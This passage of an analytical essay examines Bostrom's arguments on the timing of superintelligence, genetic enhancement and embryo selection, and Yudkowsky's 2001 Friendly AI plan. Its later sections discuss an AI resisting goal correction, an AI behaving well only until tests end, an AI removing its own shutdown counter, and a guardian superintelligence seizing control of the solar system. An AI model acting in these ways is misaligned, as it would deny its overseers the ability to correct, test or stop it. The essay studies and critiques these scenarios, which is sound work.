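| Superintelligence first | 0.70 × 0.98 | 68.6% |
| Superintelligence first, but haste raises its risk to 50% | 0.50 × 0.98 | 49% |
| Nanotechnology first, and the extra time cuts the risk from superintelligence to 10% | 0.80 × 0.90 | 72% |
| Nanotechnology only | 0.80 | 80% |

In the simplest case, facing superintelligence before nanotechnology is better by 12.6 percentage points. If the risk from superintelligence is the same whenever it arrives, the size of that risk doesn't affect which order is better. Whether it is 30 per cent or 90, people would do better to face superintelligence first because, if they survived, they would have its help with nanotechnology. Bostrom could therefore greatly fear superintelligence and still want it early.

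Timing can change the answer, however. Nanotechnology should come first if haste would raise the risk from superintelligence above about 43 per cent while a later superintelligence would still carry a 30 per cent risk, or if the extra time would cut the risk from superintelligence from 30 per cent to below about 14 per cent. Bostrom's phrase "with great care, as soon as possible" covers both considerations but leaves open how much delay is worth accepting for more care. Of the four conditions, benevolence is less likely to be met by an earlier guardian if its builders had to hurry. Yudkowsky's point about computing power favours building superintelligence first, since nanotechnology would probably produce much more powerful computers, which could make a later superintelligence more dangerous.

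The last row shows that, with these numbers, people do best if they never build superintelligence, so the argument for building it first depends heavily on the claim that it is unavoidable. Bostrom could have replied that giving it up for ever might itself be a crunch, because humanity might never reach posthumanity without it. That reply persuades only those who share his view of humanity's potential. For someone who mainly wants people to survive, a lasting ban would be the best option if it could work, but Bostrom argues that people probably couldn't enforce one.

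### A guardian in the appendix

The example treats superintelligence as protection against other technologies and counts the danger from superintelligence itself only once, as if people would build just one. If they build three, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of causing disaster, the chance of surviving all three is about 34 per cent, even without any risk from nanotechnology. Counting the danger once is correct only if the first superintelligence makes all the later ones harmless. In 2003 Bostrom thought that the first would quite possibly have no rivals, which would justify counting the danger once, but he did not mention this when he argued about the order in which to develop the technologies.

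The 2002 paper gives a friendly superintelligence a guarding role only in an appendix about whimpers. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them might be very fast. Some, which Bostrom called hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on play or other activities with no economic use. He expected minds that spent everything on production to outcompete them. With nearly perfect property rights, the hobbyists might keep what they had while their share of all resources shrank. Without such rights, they would probably die out, along with much of what people value.

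A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but societies without the tax would grow faster and eventually outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that this protection might work only under a singleton, such as a friendly superintelligence.

Such a singleton resembles a guardian because it would have to control every competitor, including other superintelligent ones. But the harm it prevents is a gradual one that nobody has to intend. Bostrom described the appendix as a suggestive narrative rather than a proof. He did not consider how a friendly superintelligence would become a singleton, or what it would do about a hostile rival that was already running.

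### What Bostrom thinks now

People never had to choose between the two technologies in the way Bostrom imagined. Nobody has built an assembler of the kind he feared, while AI has advanced very quickly, mostly for commercial reasons. Bostrom returned to the question of timing with a different argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

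About 170,000 people die each day from ordinary causes. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

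The 97 per cent limit depends on an enormous gain in lifespan. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), published in November, gives Bostrom's estimate as 1,200 to 1,400 years. Using 1,200 years hardly changes the limit, so the dispute is over whether superintelligence would bring lifespans anywhere near that long and whose lives should count.

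Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He had raised this possibility in a 2002 footnote, suggesting that 150,000 deaths a day might be part of an existential disaster already under way if a good future has to include most of the people now alive, but he left the question open. His main rule then was to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster, and in another 2003 paper he showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made the future safer.

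His new model also covers the choice of when to launch. Let *p* be the initial risk of catastrophe and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. People gain the most expected years of life if they wait for

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or launch at once if the result is zero or less. Take an initial risk of 50 per cent. If research removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, waiting isn't worth the deaths it costs, and people should launch immediately. If it removes 10 per cent a year, they should wait about nine years. If it removes 50 per cent a year, about four years are enough. After the nine-year wait, the launch would still have a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

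Someone who wants above all to prevent existential disaster, as Bostrom did in 2002, would wait much longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighed the risk of launching against the risk that some other disaster strikes first. In such a model, it is worth waiting another year as long as doing so raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the yearly risk from other disasters. If that background risk is, for illustration, 0.1 per cent a year, and the launch risk has the same initial value of 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 38 years and the risk at launch is just under 1 per cent. If the background risk is 0.5 per cent a year, the best wait is about 23 years and the risk at launch is about 4.5 per cent.

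Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that it would be rational for selfish people who valued their own survival to accept even larger risks. The gap between 1 per cent and 19 per cent in these examples supports that worry. Bostrom had also planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but he wrote in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had left this for future work, which "might never get done".

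His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have AI capable of becoming superintelligent, then perhaps pause for a few months or years before using it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer takes it by giving up some of its lead. But he also writes that nobody knows who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. If he is right, the leader could not pause for years without an agreement among its competitors or pressure from governments.

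Bostrom still holds part of the old argument. He expects an aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, and he objects to a pause partly because it would prolong exposure to threats that more advanced AI could reduce. He no longer relies on the claim that people will have to take the risk of building superintelligence sooner or later. He now compares building it with never building it, and fears that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Death from age and disease has largely replaced the danger of nanotechnology, which he stressed in 2002, as his reason for building superintelligence.

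He has also noticed, as the 2002 argument did not, that people will have weaker AI before superintelligence, and that it could help them make biological weapons, build swarms of armed drones or start a major war. Hurrying towards superintelligence would bring these dangers forward too, before anything existed that could counter them. In the worked example, superintelligence cannot reduce the risk of such a disaster to 2 per cent if it arrives after the disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise separate problems that people can leave to an aligned superintelligence from those that arise too early. Bostrom argues from this that any pause should be short once the weaker AI exists. It is equally a reason to prepare defences against weapons before then, as his policy of differential development would recommend.

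Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads it as mostly an argument for rushing, and finds that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger people, because they have less time to wait. Häggström, who is 58, fears the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65.

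## Enhanced humans as a threat and as a defence

Bostrom counted human intelligence enhancement among the technologies to speed up, because it could reduce many other risks. In the same year, the legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed in *Protecting the Endangered Human* that one form of enhancement, genetic changes that pass from parents to children, be made an international crime. They argued that such changes could create a new human species, and that either species might then try to wipe out the other.

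### "Genetic genocide"

George Annas, a professor of health law at Boston University, had already made the argument in a speech prepared for the United Nations' World Conference against Racism in Durban in September 2001. In *Genism, Racism, and the Prospect of Genetic Genocide*, Annas (2001) used "genism" for the theory that genes determine people's distinctive characteristics and abilities. Humans are 99.9 per cent genetically identical, which many geneticists saw as an argument against racism. But the other 0.1 per cent amounts to about three million differences, and Annas feared that people would search for them and use them against each other.

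Annas expected worse from attempts to improve the genome. He thought ordinary people and "posthumans" were extremely unlikely to accept each other as equals. Ordinary people might imprison or kill the posthumans out of fear, or the posthumans might enslave or slaughter ordinary people as an inferior subspecies. He called this "genetic genocide" and thought it the most likely result of trying to create better humans. *Genetic engineering widens the wealth gap* (Health-e, 2001) reported the speech as a warning that humanity might split into "super-humans" and slaves.

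In their 2002 article, Annas and colleagues suggested that doctors who could clone people might go on to alter the cloned cells, hoping to produce better children. If this worked, a new species or subspecies would emerge. They drew on the biologist Lee Silver, who expected competitive parents to buy genetic advantages for their children until humanity divided into the "GenRich" and "the naturals". They dismissed the hope that everyone would get the improvements, since fewer than one person in ten had access to modern medical care.

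Enhanced and ordinary humans could end up killing each other even without hatred, if each group expected an attack and thought it safer to strike first. However, the first enhanced children would have ordinary parents and, in many cases, ordinary brothers and sisters, so two hostile camps would be slow to form. Annas relied mainly on humanity's past record to argue that differences between the groups could lead to slaughter.

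If posthumans won a conflict with ordinary humans, ordinary humans would be extinct, but by Bostrom's definition this need not be an existential disaster, because intelligent life from Earth would continue. If ordinary humans won, humanity would survive, but it would have committed genocide against the posthumans.

### The draft treaty

The proposed Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species came out of a conference in Boston later that September. It would have required governments to regulate fertility clinics and to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately altered in an inheritable way. No country could have exempted itself from particular articles. Annas and colleagues wanted two new international crimes to go with the treaty. They left most enforcement details for later, but wanted a broadly representative body to publicly denounce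 violators.

The ban was meant to shift the burden of proof to anyone who wanted to alter the species, who would first have to persuade the world to change the law. In Durban, Annas had suggested a body that could approve such experiments in advance. He had wanted this body to cover transplants of pig organs too, because they might pass a new virus to humans.

Gregory Stock, a supporter of genetic enhancement, objected that such a treaty would be unenforceable, because every country would have an economic reason to break it and capture the market. Vinge had said much the same about bans on AI. Governments never adopted the treaty, but no country has tried to capture the market. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. This is only weak evidence against Stock,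 because the edits were meant to make the girls resistant to HIV, and nobody yet has a genetic improvement in intelligence that would be worth breaking a treaty for.

### Hughes's reply: rights belong to persons

The sociologist James Hughes is a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. In *Humanism for personhood*, Hughes (2004) accused Annas and Andrews of "human-racism" for writing that membership of the human species is central to human rights. He replied that rights depend on personhood, meaning the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience. He drew on John Locke, who defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same being at different times. By this standard, a posthuman or a machine could have full rights and great apes might have a claim to something close to them, but a fetus or a brain-dead patient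 would not qualify.

Hughes gives a good reason why humans and posthumans ought to treat each other as equals, but Annas predicted that they would not. Enslaved Africans met Locke's definition of a person during his lifetime, and it did not protect them. In reply, Hughes points out that campaigners freed the slaves and won votes for women by insisting on shared capacities, and he wants a similar campaign for posthumans before they exist.

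Hughes's standard also carries a risk for ordinary people. He takes the claims of apes seriously because of their mental complexity, and a much more intelligent posthuman could use the same reasoning to set the threshold for full rights above us. Locke's definition prevents this only if the posthumans agree to use it.

### Whether gene editing could create a new species

Annas and colleagues assumed that enough enhancement would produce a new species, but Aleksandra Kornienko concluded in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* (2025) that this was very unlikely without a totalitarian state.

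She began with genetic distance. Any two people differ at about three million of the roughly three billion letters in the genome, and a modern human differs from a Neanderthal at about three times as many. She set a lower threshold for "superhumans", a difference of six million letters, and thought enhancement very unlikely to reach even that. Parents would also want different things for their children, such as musical talent, strength or kindness, so enhanced people would not all have the same changes.

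A few genetic changes can have large effects, so counting the DNA letters that differ does not settle whether enhanced people would be a separate species. As Kornienko notes, biologists often give more weight to reproductive isolation, where two groups do not interbreed. It can arise quickly. On one Galápagos island, an immigrant finch bred with local birds, and within two generations their large-beaked descendants were breeding only with each other. Enhanced people might likewise find everyone else unattractive, but Kornienko doubts that a modern society could prevent every mixed marriage. Geneticists could also make the two groups unable to have children together, for example by altering the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other. This would not benefit the child and would leave them infertile with most of humanity, so she expects only a government in control of reproduction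 would impose it.

This is a strong argument that enhancement would not create a new species, but the genocide Annas warns of would require only that people believe it had. Kornienko herself points out that racists have treated groups of people as subspecies without any genetic basis, and that the public might see enhanced people in the same way.

Her reasons for expecting enhanced people to be peaceful are weaker. She observes that mathematicians and professional basketball players are far above average in some respects and have not formed supremacist movements, whereas present-day supremacists tend to be poor and badly educated. But eight of the fifteen men at the Wannsee Conference of 1942, which coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, held doctorates. Ability does not seem to protect people from supremacist ideas once a state backs those ideas.

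The Neanderthals also show that a human species can disappear without a war. Kornienko reports that researchers have found no substantial evidence of mass violence against them. The Neanderthals probably adapted less well to a changing climate, lost the competition for resources and partly interbred with our ancestors. Moravec's robots would also displace people through competition, but people could not interbreed with them.

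### Takeover by an upload

Genetic enhancement takes effect slowly and in many families at once, but Bostrom described a kind of enhancement that might happen quickly and in only one individual. In his scenario, scientists create an upload of a human before anyone builds human-level AI. Its owner, or the upload itself, then enhances it, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next one.

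If this process is sudden, one upload becomes superintelligent while everyone else stays about as clever as before. It could quickly invent new technologies and, if it wanted no rivals, stop anyone else from uploading. The future would then reflect the preferences of one person, possibly a selfish one. Bostrom classed this narrow posthuman future as a "shriek".

The scenario depends on how quickly one upload pulls ahead of the others. If a hundred people uploaded in the same month and improved at the same rate, none of them could easily dominate the rest. The scenario also assumes that an upload would understand its own workings well enough to improve them. Scientists might copy a brain in full detail without knowing how it thinks. The upload would then at first gain only speed and the ability to be copied, though a thousand fast copies of a good engineer would still be a formidable team.

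The three kinds of mind compare as follows.

| | Genetically enhanced people | Uploads | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement | About 20 years before each generation can contribute | As fast as someone can add computers or edit the mind | As fast as someone can add computers or improve the software |
| Likeness to human motives | Human, with the usual variety | Human at first, but each edit may change them | Whatever its design and training produce |
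| Number of actors | Potentially millions of families | Possibly one person, with many copies | A few companies or governments, with many copies |

An upload is therefore dangerous in nearly the same way as an AI. Its human motives are some comfort, since few people would destroy the Earth for an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips. But people have no experience predicting how someone would behave with more power than any dictator has had, and an edit that improves the upload's reasoning could damage its conscience.

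Genetically enhanced people mostly pose the same danger as AI, but more slowly. Each step of an intelligence explosion among them would take decades, which would give everyone else time to react or to obtain the same improvements. Well before the third or fourth generation, some of them would probably have worked out how to build AI or uploads, and humanity would then face the faster danger. The one risk specific to enhanced people is the mutual fear that Annas described, which could cause persecution or war but is a less direct path to extinction than a machine that can copy itself.

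### What embryo selection adds

No clinic can yet edit an embryo for intelligence, but some companies already help parents choose among unedited embryos. A couple using in vitro fertilisation has several embryos tested, and the company scores each one by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then pick the embryo with the highest score. Annas's treaty would not have stopped this, because its ban on altering embryos did not extend to choosing among them. An early draft of the treaty only suggested that countries might license embryo screening.

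The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

*k* × 15 × √(*R*²/2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores, and *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic score explains. The formula halves *R*² because embryos from the same parents vary only about half as much genetically as the whole population. *k* is how many standard deviations the best of several embryos is above their average, about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

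| Variation explained by the score | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 15% | 4.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 50%, close to the theoretical limit | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

Published estimates of the gain have risen as polygenic scores have improved. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points. In 2024 the Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering a gain of more than six points from ten embryos, which by the formula requires a score that explains about 13 per cent of the variation. No one has yet compared these predictions with adult test results, because the children are still too young.

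A gain of six IQ points would hardly be noticeable in one child, but across a population it would make very high scores more common. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If selection raised the average by six points and left the spread unchanged, about one in 215 would. This is still far from creating a new species, and parents with only a few healthy embryos would gain less.

Larger gains would require repeated selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them with those from other embryos, and select again before any child was born. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that five such rounds might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Nobody can yet do this with human cells, and the resulting child would still need about 20 years to grow up.

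### What Hawking said in 2001

The day before the Durban speech, Britain's Independent on Sunday reported that the physicist Stephen Hawking wanted humans to be genetically engineered so that computers would not overtake them (Carrell, 2001, *Hawking*). He had made the proposal in an interview with the German magazine Focus. Lower down, the article mentioned his alternative of wiring computers to the brain.

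The website KurzweilAI.net asked Hawking for his original words and printed a correction two weeks later. Angelica (2001) explained in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* that Focus had asked him which was more likely to succeed humanity, intelligent robots or a genetically engineered super-race. Hawking answered that genetic engineering could improve the human race but would be slow, because people would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect. He said that computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months, and that there was a real danger they would become intelligent and take over. He called it urgent to develop direct connections between brains and computers, so that computers would add to human intelligence.

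The newspapers' headlines featured genetic modification, the slower of Hawking's two proposals. Angelica blamed this on translation from English into German and back. Carrell's article did include both proposals and Hawking's remark that genetic modification would take a long time, so its main fault was its emphasis.

Kurzweil had responded to the first reports by calling the genetic plan unrealistic and "absurdly slow". He expected machines to surpass humans before the first engineered generation grew up. When he saw Hawking's original words, he said they were closer to his own view. Hawking's figures support both men. In the 18 years it takes a child to grow up, computing power that doubles every 18 months doubles 12 times, a 4,096-fold increase. The twins from He Jiankui's experiment, the first people known to have edited genomes, will not turn 18 until 2036.

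Connecting a brain to a computer would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but it is less clear that it would protect anyone. The brain would not become faster. As the computer improved, it would do more of the thinking, and the person would either approve its conclusions without fully understanding them or slow it down. A rival who left out the human would have the faster system. Vinge makes the same argument about built-in safety rules, which would put a system at a disadvantage against rivals without them.

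In a late essay that Kornienko quotes, Hawking worried about enhancement itself. He predicted that some people would be unable to resist improving themselves, and that unimproved humans would be unable to compete and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant."

### Whether more geniuses would make AI safer

Enhanced people might also protect humanity by working out how to make AI safe. The computer scientist Wei Dai had urged this since 2004 as an alternative to the Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI itself. He proposed using cloning or embryo selection to raise many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, with IQs of 180 or more, and delaying AI until they were old enough to work on the problem. The treaty of 2002 would have made the cloning a crime. Present methods of embryo selection would produce too few such people to be useful. By the same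 arithmetic as before, a gain of six points would produce on average fewer than one person with an IQ of 180 among a million children of average parents.

Yudkowsky tentatively rejected the idea. He doubted that enhancing people was easier or safer than building Friendly AI, but wrote that he might switch jobs if someone found an enhancement technique that was.

The argument resumed in late 2025, when Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) criticised the old plan more broadly. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in a comment that he described as about 75 per cent his honest opinion and 25 per cent devil's advocacy. He argued that the world's existing geniuses mostly do not work on Friendly AI and have probably done more to advance unfriendly AI. His starting assumption was that more geniuses would speed up everything, so people would probably reach the same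 bad outcome sooner.

Byrnes saw little sign that people clever enough to build dangerous AI would realise they shouldn't if they were cleverer still, because awareness of the risk seemed to him largely unrelated to raw intelligence. Cleverer leaders might make better decisions, but millions of people are already cleverer than the politicians and executives in charge and have not replaced them. He found it more appealing to select for good judgement as well as intelligence, but the science for that does not exist. In an update on 13 December he added that, even if it did, parents would have no particular reason to choose the personalities that would help.

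Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now works on reprogenetics, the genetic improvement of future children, had published the opposite case a month earlier. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) argued that greater human intelligence would do more to make AI safe than to make it dangerous. People can develop AI by trial and error, because failed attempts do little harm and teach them something. They cannot make superintelligence safe that way if the first serious failure kills everyone, so they have to get it right by thinking, and safety should therefore benefit more from better thinkers. He also argued that a world in which millions of geniuses were curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI, and that AI developers would find it hard to dismiss warnings from people who were clearly more intelligent than they were.

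He then argued against his own position in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which distinguishes large, expensive training runs from exploratory research into new ideas for AI. Geniuses would speed up the exploratory research most, because its main shortage is good ideas. Governments would find this research hard to regulate because it needs only ordinary computers. Laws, by contrast, depend on people who are already alive taking the time to understand the danger and negotiate, and enhanced children would do little to speed up that process.

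Suppose dangerous AI needs 20 more years of research, safe AI needs 30, and an effective international ban needs 12 years of politics. The ban arrives in time. If geniuses double the speed of all research but not of politics, dangerous AI takes 10 years, safe AI takes 15, and the ban comes two years too late. If they double the speed of dangerous research but quadruple the speed of safety research, safe AI takes seven and a half years and arrives first. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree about which of these cases is closer to the truth. The behaviour of today's geniuses supports Byrnes's view, but they grew up when few people had heard of the danger.

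As a defence, enhanced people would meet some of the four conditions more easily than a guardian AI. Their motives would be human, and if everyone had access to enhancement, no single person would hold the power. They could not stop a hostile superintelligence themselves, so they would have to prevent its creation or design something that could stop it. Their greatest difficulty is arriving in time. Benson-Tilsen concedes in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) that reprogenetics is almost useless if AI capable of taking over the world arrives within 15 years. He does not think a faster method is available, because adult brains have lost much of their flexibility, each experiment on them takes months or years, and he considers uploading very dangerous.

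He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because AI might take longer than most people expect. One of his reasons is that current systems mostly reproduce skills that humans have demonstrated and are poor at creating new concepts. That claim is harder to defend now that the best systems outperform most specialists in parts of mathematics. His other argument does not depend on a particular forecast. Suppose dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and enhanced people would make the world safe after 40 years instead of 50. The chance of reaching that point before dangerous AI arrives rises from 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 per cent, to 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9 per cent. With a yearly chance of 10 per cent, the improvement is only about one percentage point.

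This calculation assumes that enhanced people do not bring dangerous AI closer, but Byrnes expects that they will. If the yearly risk is 5 per cent and they start work after 20 years, the whole benefit disappears if they raise the risk to about 7.4 per cent from then on.

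## Creating Friendly AI, the 2001 plan for a guardian superintelligence

Yudkowsky released *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. It was the source of the Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI, the plan Wei Dai wanted to replace. Yudkowsky (2001) says in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that he started the paper as a "small subpaper" of a longer work on AI design, but it took him eight months and grew to more than twice the length of the rest of that work. Most of the paper is about how to make an AI benevolent. A much shorter part predicts that a benevolent superintelligence would probably use its power to put the whole solar system under its protection.

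### Goals that the AI can correct

Yudkowsky planned for the worst case, as an engineer does. The engineer of a toll bridge should assume ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks, even though someone forecasting the bridge's income should assume that few people will use it. Yudkowsky assumed an AI that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, controls its own nanotechnology and can hide its thoughts. He also assumed that its programmers would make basic philosophical mistakes. They could not repair such an AI from outside, so it would have to want to find and correct their mistakes itself.

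In Yudkowsky's design, friendliness is the AI's only supergoal, the one goal it pursues for its own sake. It would try to become more intelligent, for example, only because that would let it help people more. As a working definition, he based friendliness on what individuals want. The AI should try to fulfil people's requests, and should not cause them pain, kill them or change them without their consent.

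He expected this definition to need correcting. But a mind that judges every action by its present goals, as Bostrom described, would resist correction if it was certain of those goals. For example, if it had three goals and the programmers wanted to delete one, agreeing would leave its future self pursuing only the other two.

Yudkowsky's solution, which he called external reference semantics, was to make the AI treat its goals as hypotheses. Its beliefs about friendliness would then describe something outside its mind and could be wrong, like a person's beliefs about the colour of the sky. The programmers know something about friendliness, so what they type is evidence about it. An AI with the goal of being friendly therefore has a reason to use that evidence.

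He illustrated the evidence with invented numbers. The AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is friendly. It expects the programmers to object to an unfriendly action nine times out of ten, and to object to a friendly one by mistake once in 10,000 times. Its estimate then changes as follows.

| What the programmers say | Chance that the action is unfriendly |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| "It is friendly" | 0.14% |
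| "It is unfriendly" | 99.9% |
| They have had time to comment and stay silent | 4.8% |

One objection reverses the AI's opinion only because of the numbers it starts with. If it had been 99.99 per cent sure that the action was friendly, the same objection would have raised the chance that the action was unfriendly to only 47 per cent. If it had started at 90 per cent but believed that programmers wrongly object to one friendly action in ten, that chance would have been 50 per cent. The AI therefore stays correctable only while it is fairly unsure of itself and trusts its programmers.

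Yudkowsky knew that this trust was partly circular, since the AI would believe its programmers were reliable largely because they had told it so. He thought the AI could test this claim against experience, and he warned programmers never to exaggerate. If one in five statements they marked as 99 per cent certain turned out to be false, the AI would learn to treat "99 per cent" as meaning 80 per cent.

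An AI that accepts correction can still do harm if the correction comes too late. In a series of imaginary dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of him. In the first version, it refuses to change its mind because that would mean fewer copies. In the second, it concludes that its real goal is to satisfy the programmer, and offers to rewire his brain so that he is satisfied. In the third, it accepts his correction but apologises for having already transformed the American Midwest. In the last, it remembers that it has misunderstood goals before, reasons that a few seconds' delay would matter very little, and asks him before acting.

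Yudkowsky meant the programmers' special authority to be temporary. A mature Friendly AI would give their requests no more weight than anyone else's, and he compared it to Martin Luther King rather than to a servant. This independence would protect everyone else from programmers who wanted to misuse the AI. But if a mistake survived the AI's education, nobody could correct it afterwards without the AI's agreement. The guardian's benevolence, the first condition, would depend on how well it had learned by the time the programmers' authority ended.

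### Safeguards without restraint

Yudkowsky opposed what he called the adversarial attitude, which treats an AI as a prisoner or resentful servant to be restrained with more and more rules. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. People who want to cross a street do not worry that they might misinterpret this as an order to pave it over, because the wish is their own and they know what they meant. He wanted the AI to generate the kind of wishes a good human would. Like Bostrom, he expected such a mind to keep its goals by choice, just as Gandhi was free to become evil but did not want to.

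He still wanted safeguards, but ones that the AI would agree with. A Friendly AI should recognise that a programming error or stray radiation could damage its goals, and should help its programmers guard against this. One safeguard was a counter of self-improvements. An AI that normally made 1,000 improvements a day would stop improving itself and call the programmers after 50,000 unchecked improvements. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down. If it failed to do so, separate code would force a shutdown at 51,050.

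He also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI would face moral problems with half its mind switched off, false information and deliberately introduced biases. An AI that still chose well would have a large margin of safety. The tournaments would be good at finding honest mistakes but much worse at finding an AI that meant harm and was clever enough to behave well until the tests were over. Yudkowsky had told designers to assume this could happen. The counter has a similar weakness. He called the version that relied on code alone a "makeshift safeguard" because an AI that understood its own code could remove the counter.

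### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

Yudkowsky hoped the result would be a superintelligence, which he called the Transition Guide. It would develop nanotechnology and whatever came after it, and guide humanity safely through the transition. He expected it to have nearly absolute physical power, whether or not anyone intended this, because it would improve so much faster than everyone else. It might decide never to use that power, but he thought a Friendly AI would.

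He responded to the worry about absolute power by arguing that a designed mind need not share the drives that evolution gave humans, so it could have complete physical control without behaving like a dictator. This removes one reason to expect abuse, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in the AI's goals, which would become much more harmful as the AI grew more powerful.

The Transition Guide might then build or become a Sysop, short for "system operator", a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in human space. On a computer, the operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory. A Sysop would likewise make it impossible to kill, injure or alter people without their permission. Yudkowsky imagined someone who dislikes interference and never notices the Sysop while using their own property as they please. They get an "illegal operation"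 error only when they try to turn some of it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house.

He sketched how this might come about:

1. The Transition Guide develops nanotechnology by the fastest physically possible route.
2. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines.
4. It offers each person a choice between staying on Earth and becoming an upload with a six-billionth share of the solar system.

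The shares would be property, so that people who copied themselves without limit could not use up everyone else's. The Sysop would remain on Earth, unobtrusively if possible, for those who stayed. People could refuse to become uploads but would have no choice about the Sysop, which would already be in control before it made them any offer.

That is a problem for the fourth condition, that people could accept the guardian's power. In a mailing-list discussion of June 2002, *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, one participant objected that absolute control and absolute enforcement are evil whatever the ruler's character. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether the laws of physics were evil. Physical laws are also absolute, but they apply without interpretation, whereas a Sysop would have to decide what counts as consent when somebody is drunk, frightened or mad, and its decision would be final. Yudkowsky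 had pointed out how difficult such cases are in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* in which a citizen who goes mad could suffer for thousands of years because nobody is allowed to help without permission. In his notes on the passage, he asks how Egan defines consent, and why the citizen did not authorise help in advance.

### Why one guardian instead of many

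*Diaspora* was also Yudkowsky's main example of a future without a Sysop. Most of its people are uploads who live in "polises", communities of minds that share a computer and its rules. Each polis governs itself and lives in peace with the others. Yudkowsky did not expect such an arrangement to last, for two reasons.

The first was that an aggressor would eventually appear. Suppose each new superintelligence becomes the operating system of its own polis, and people choose where to live. Most are good, and the few bad ones keep to themselves. Sooner or later, one that wants to conquer will emerge and overrun everyone not already behind impregnable defences. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades appears.

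He gave no numbers, but the argument has a simple mathematical form. If each new superintelligence has a chance *p* of being a successful aggressor, the chance of at least one among *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of new superintelligences | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

Making each superintelligence ten times safer therefore allows only about ten times as many to be built at the same overall risk. A Sysop would end the series by preventing anyone from building another aggressor.

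His second reason applies even if every polis can defend itself perfectly. The rulers of one could then create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could intervene. He called this the "hell polis" problem. A Sysop would solve it by running underneath every community, including those with their own rules, and stepping in when someone tried to abuse another mind.

Brian Atkins, who had founded the institute with Yudkowsky, defended the first argument in an August 2001 thread by asking what stable state there could be "if not Sysop or total death". The Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (2001) replied in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* that "stable states are dead states". If he was right, it is a mistake to demand permanent peace, and a society of many powers should be judged by whether it can keep adapting to new dangers.

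### How strong the argument from repeated draws is

The formula assumes that each superintelligence's chance of being hostile is independent of the others'. This is unlikely, because builders copy each other. If 100 superintelligences all share one design, and that design has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance of meeting an aggressor is 1 per cent rather than 63 per cent. But if the design does turn out to be hostile, all 100 are aggressors and none is left to resist them. Using varied designs therefore raises the chance that at least one superintelligence is hostile, but lowers the chance that all of them are.

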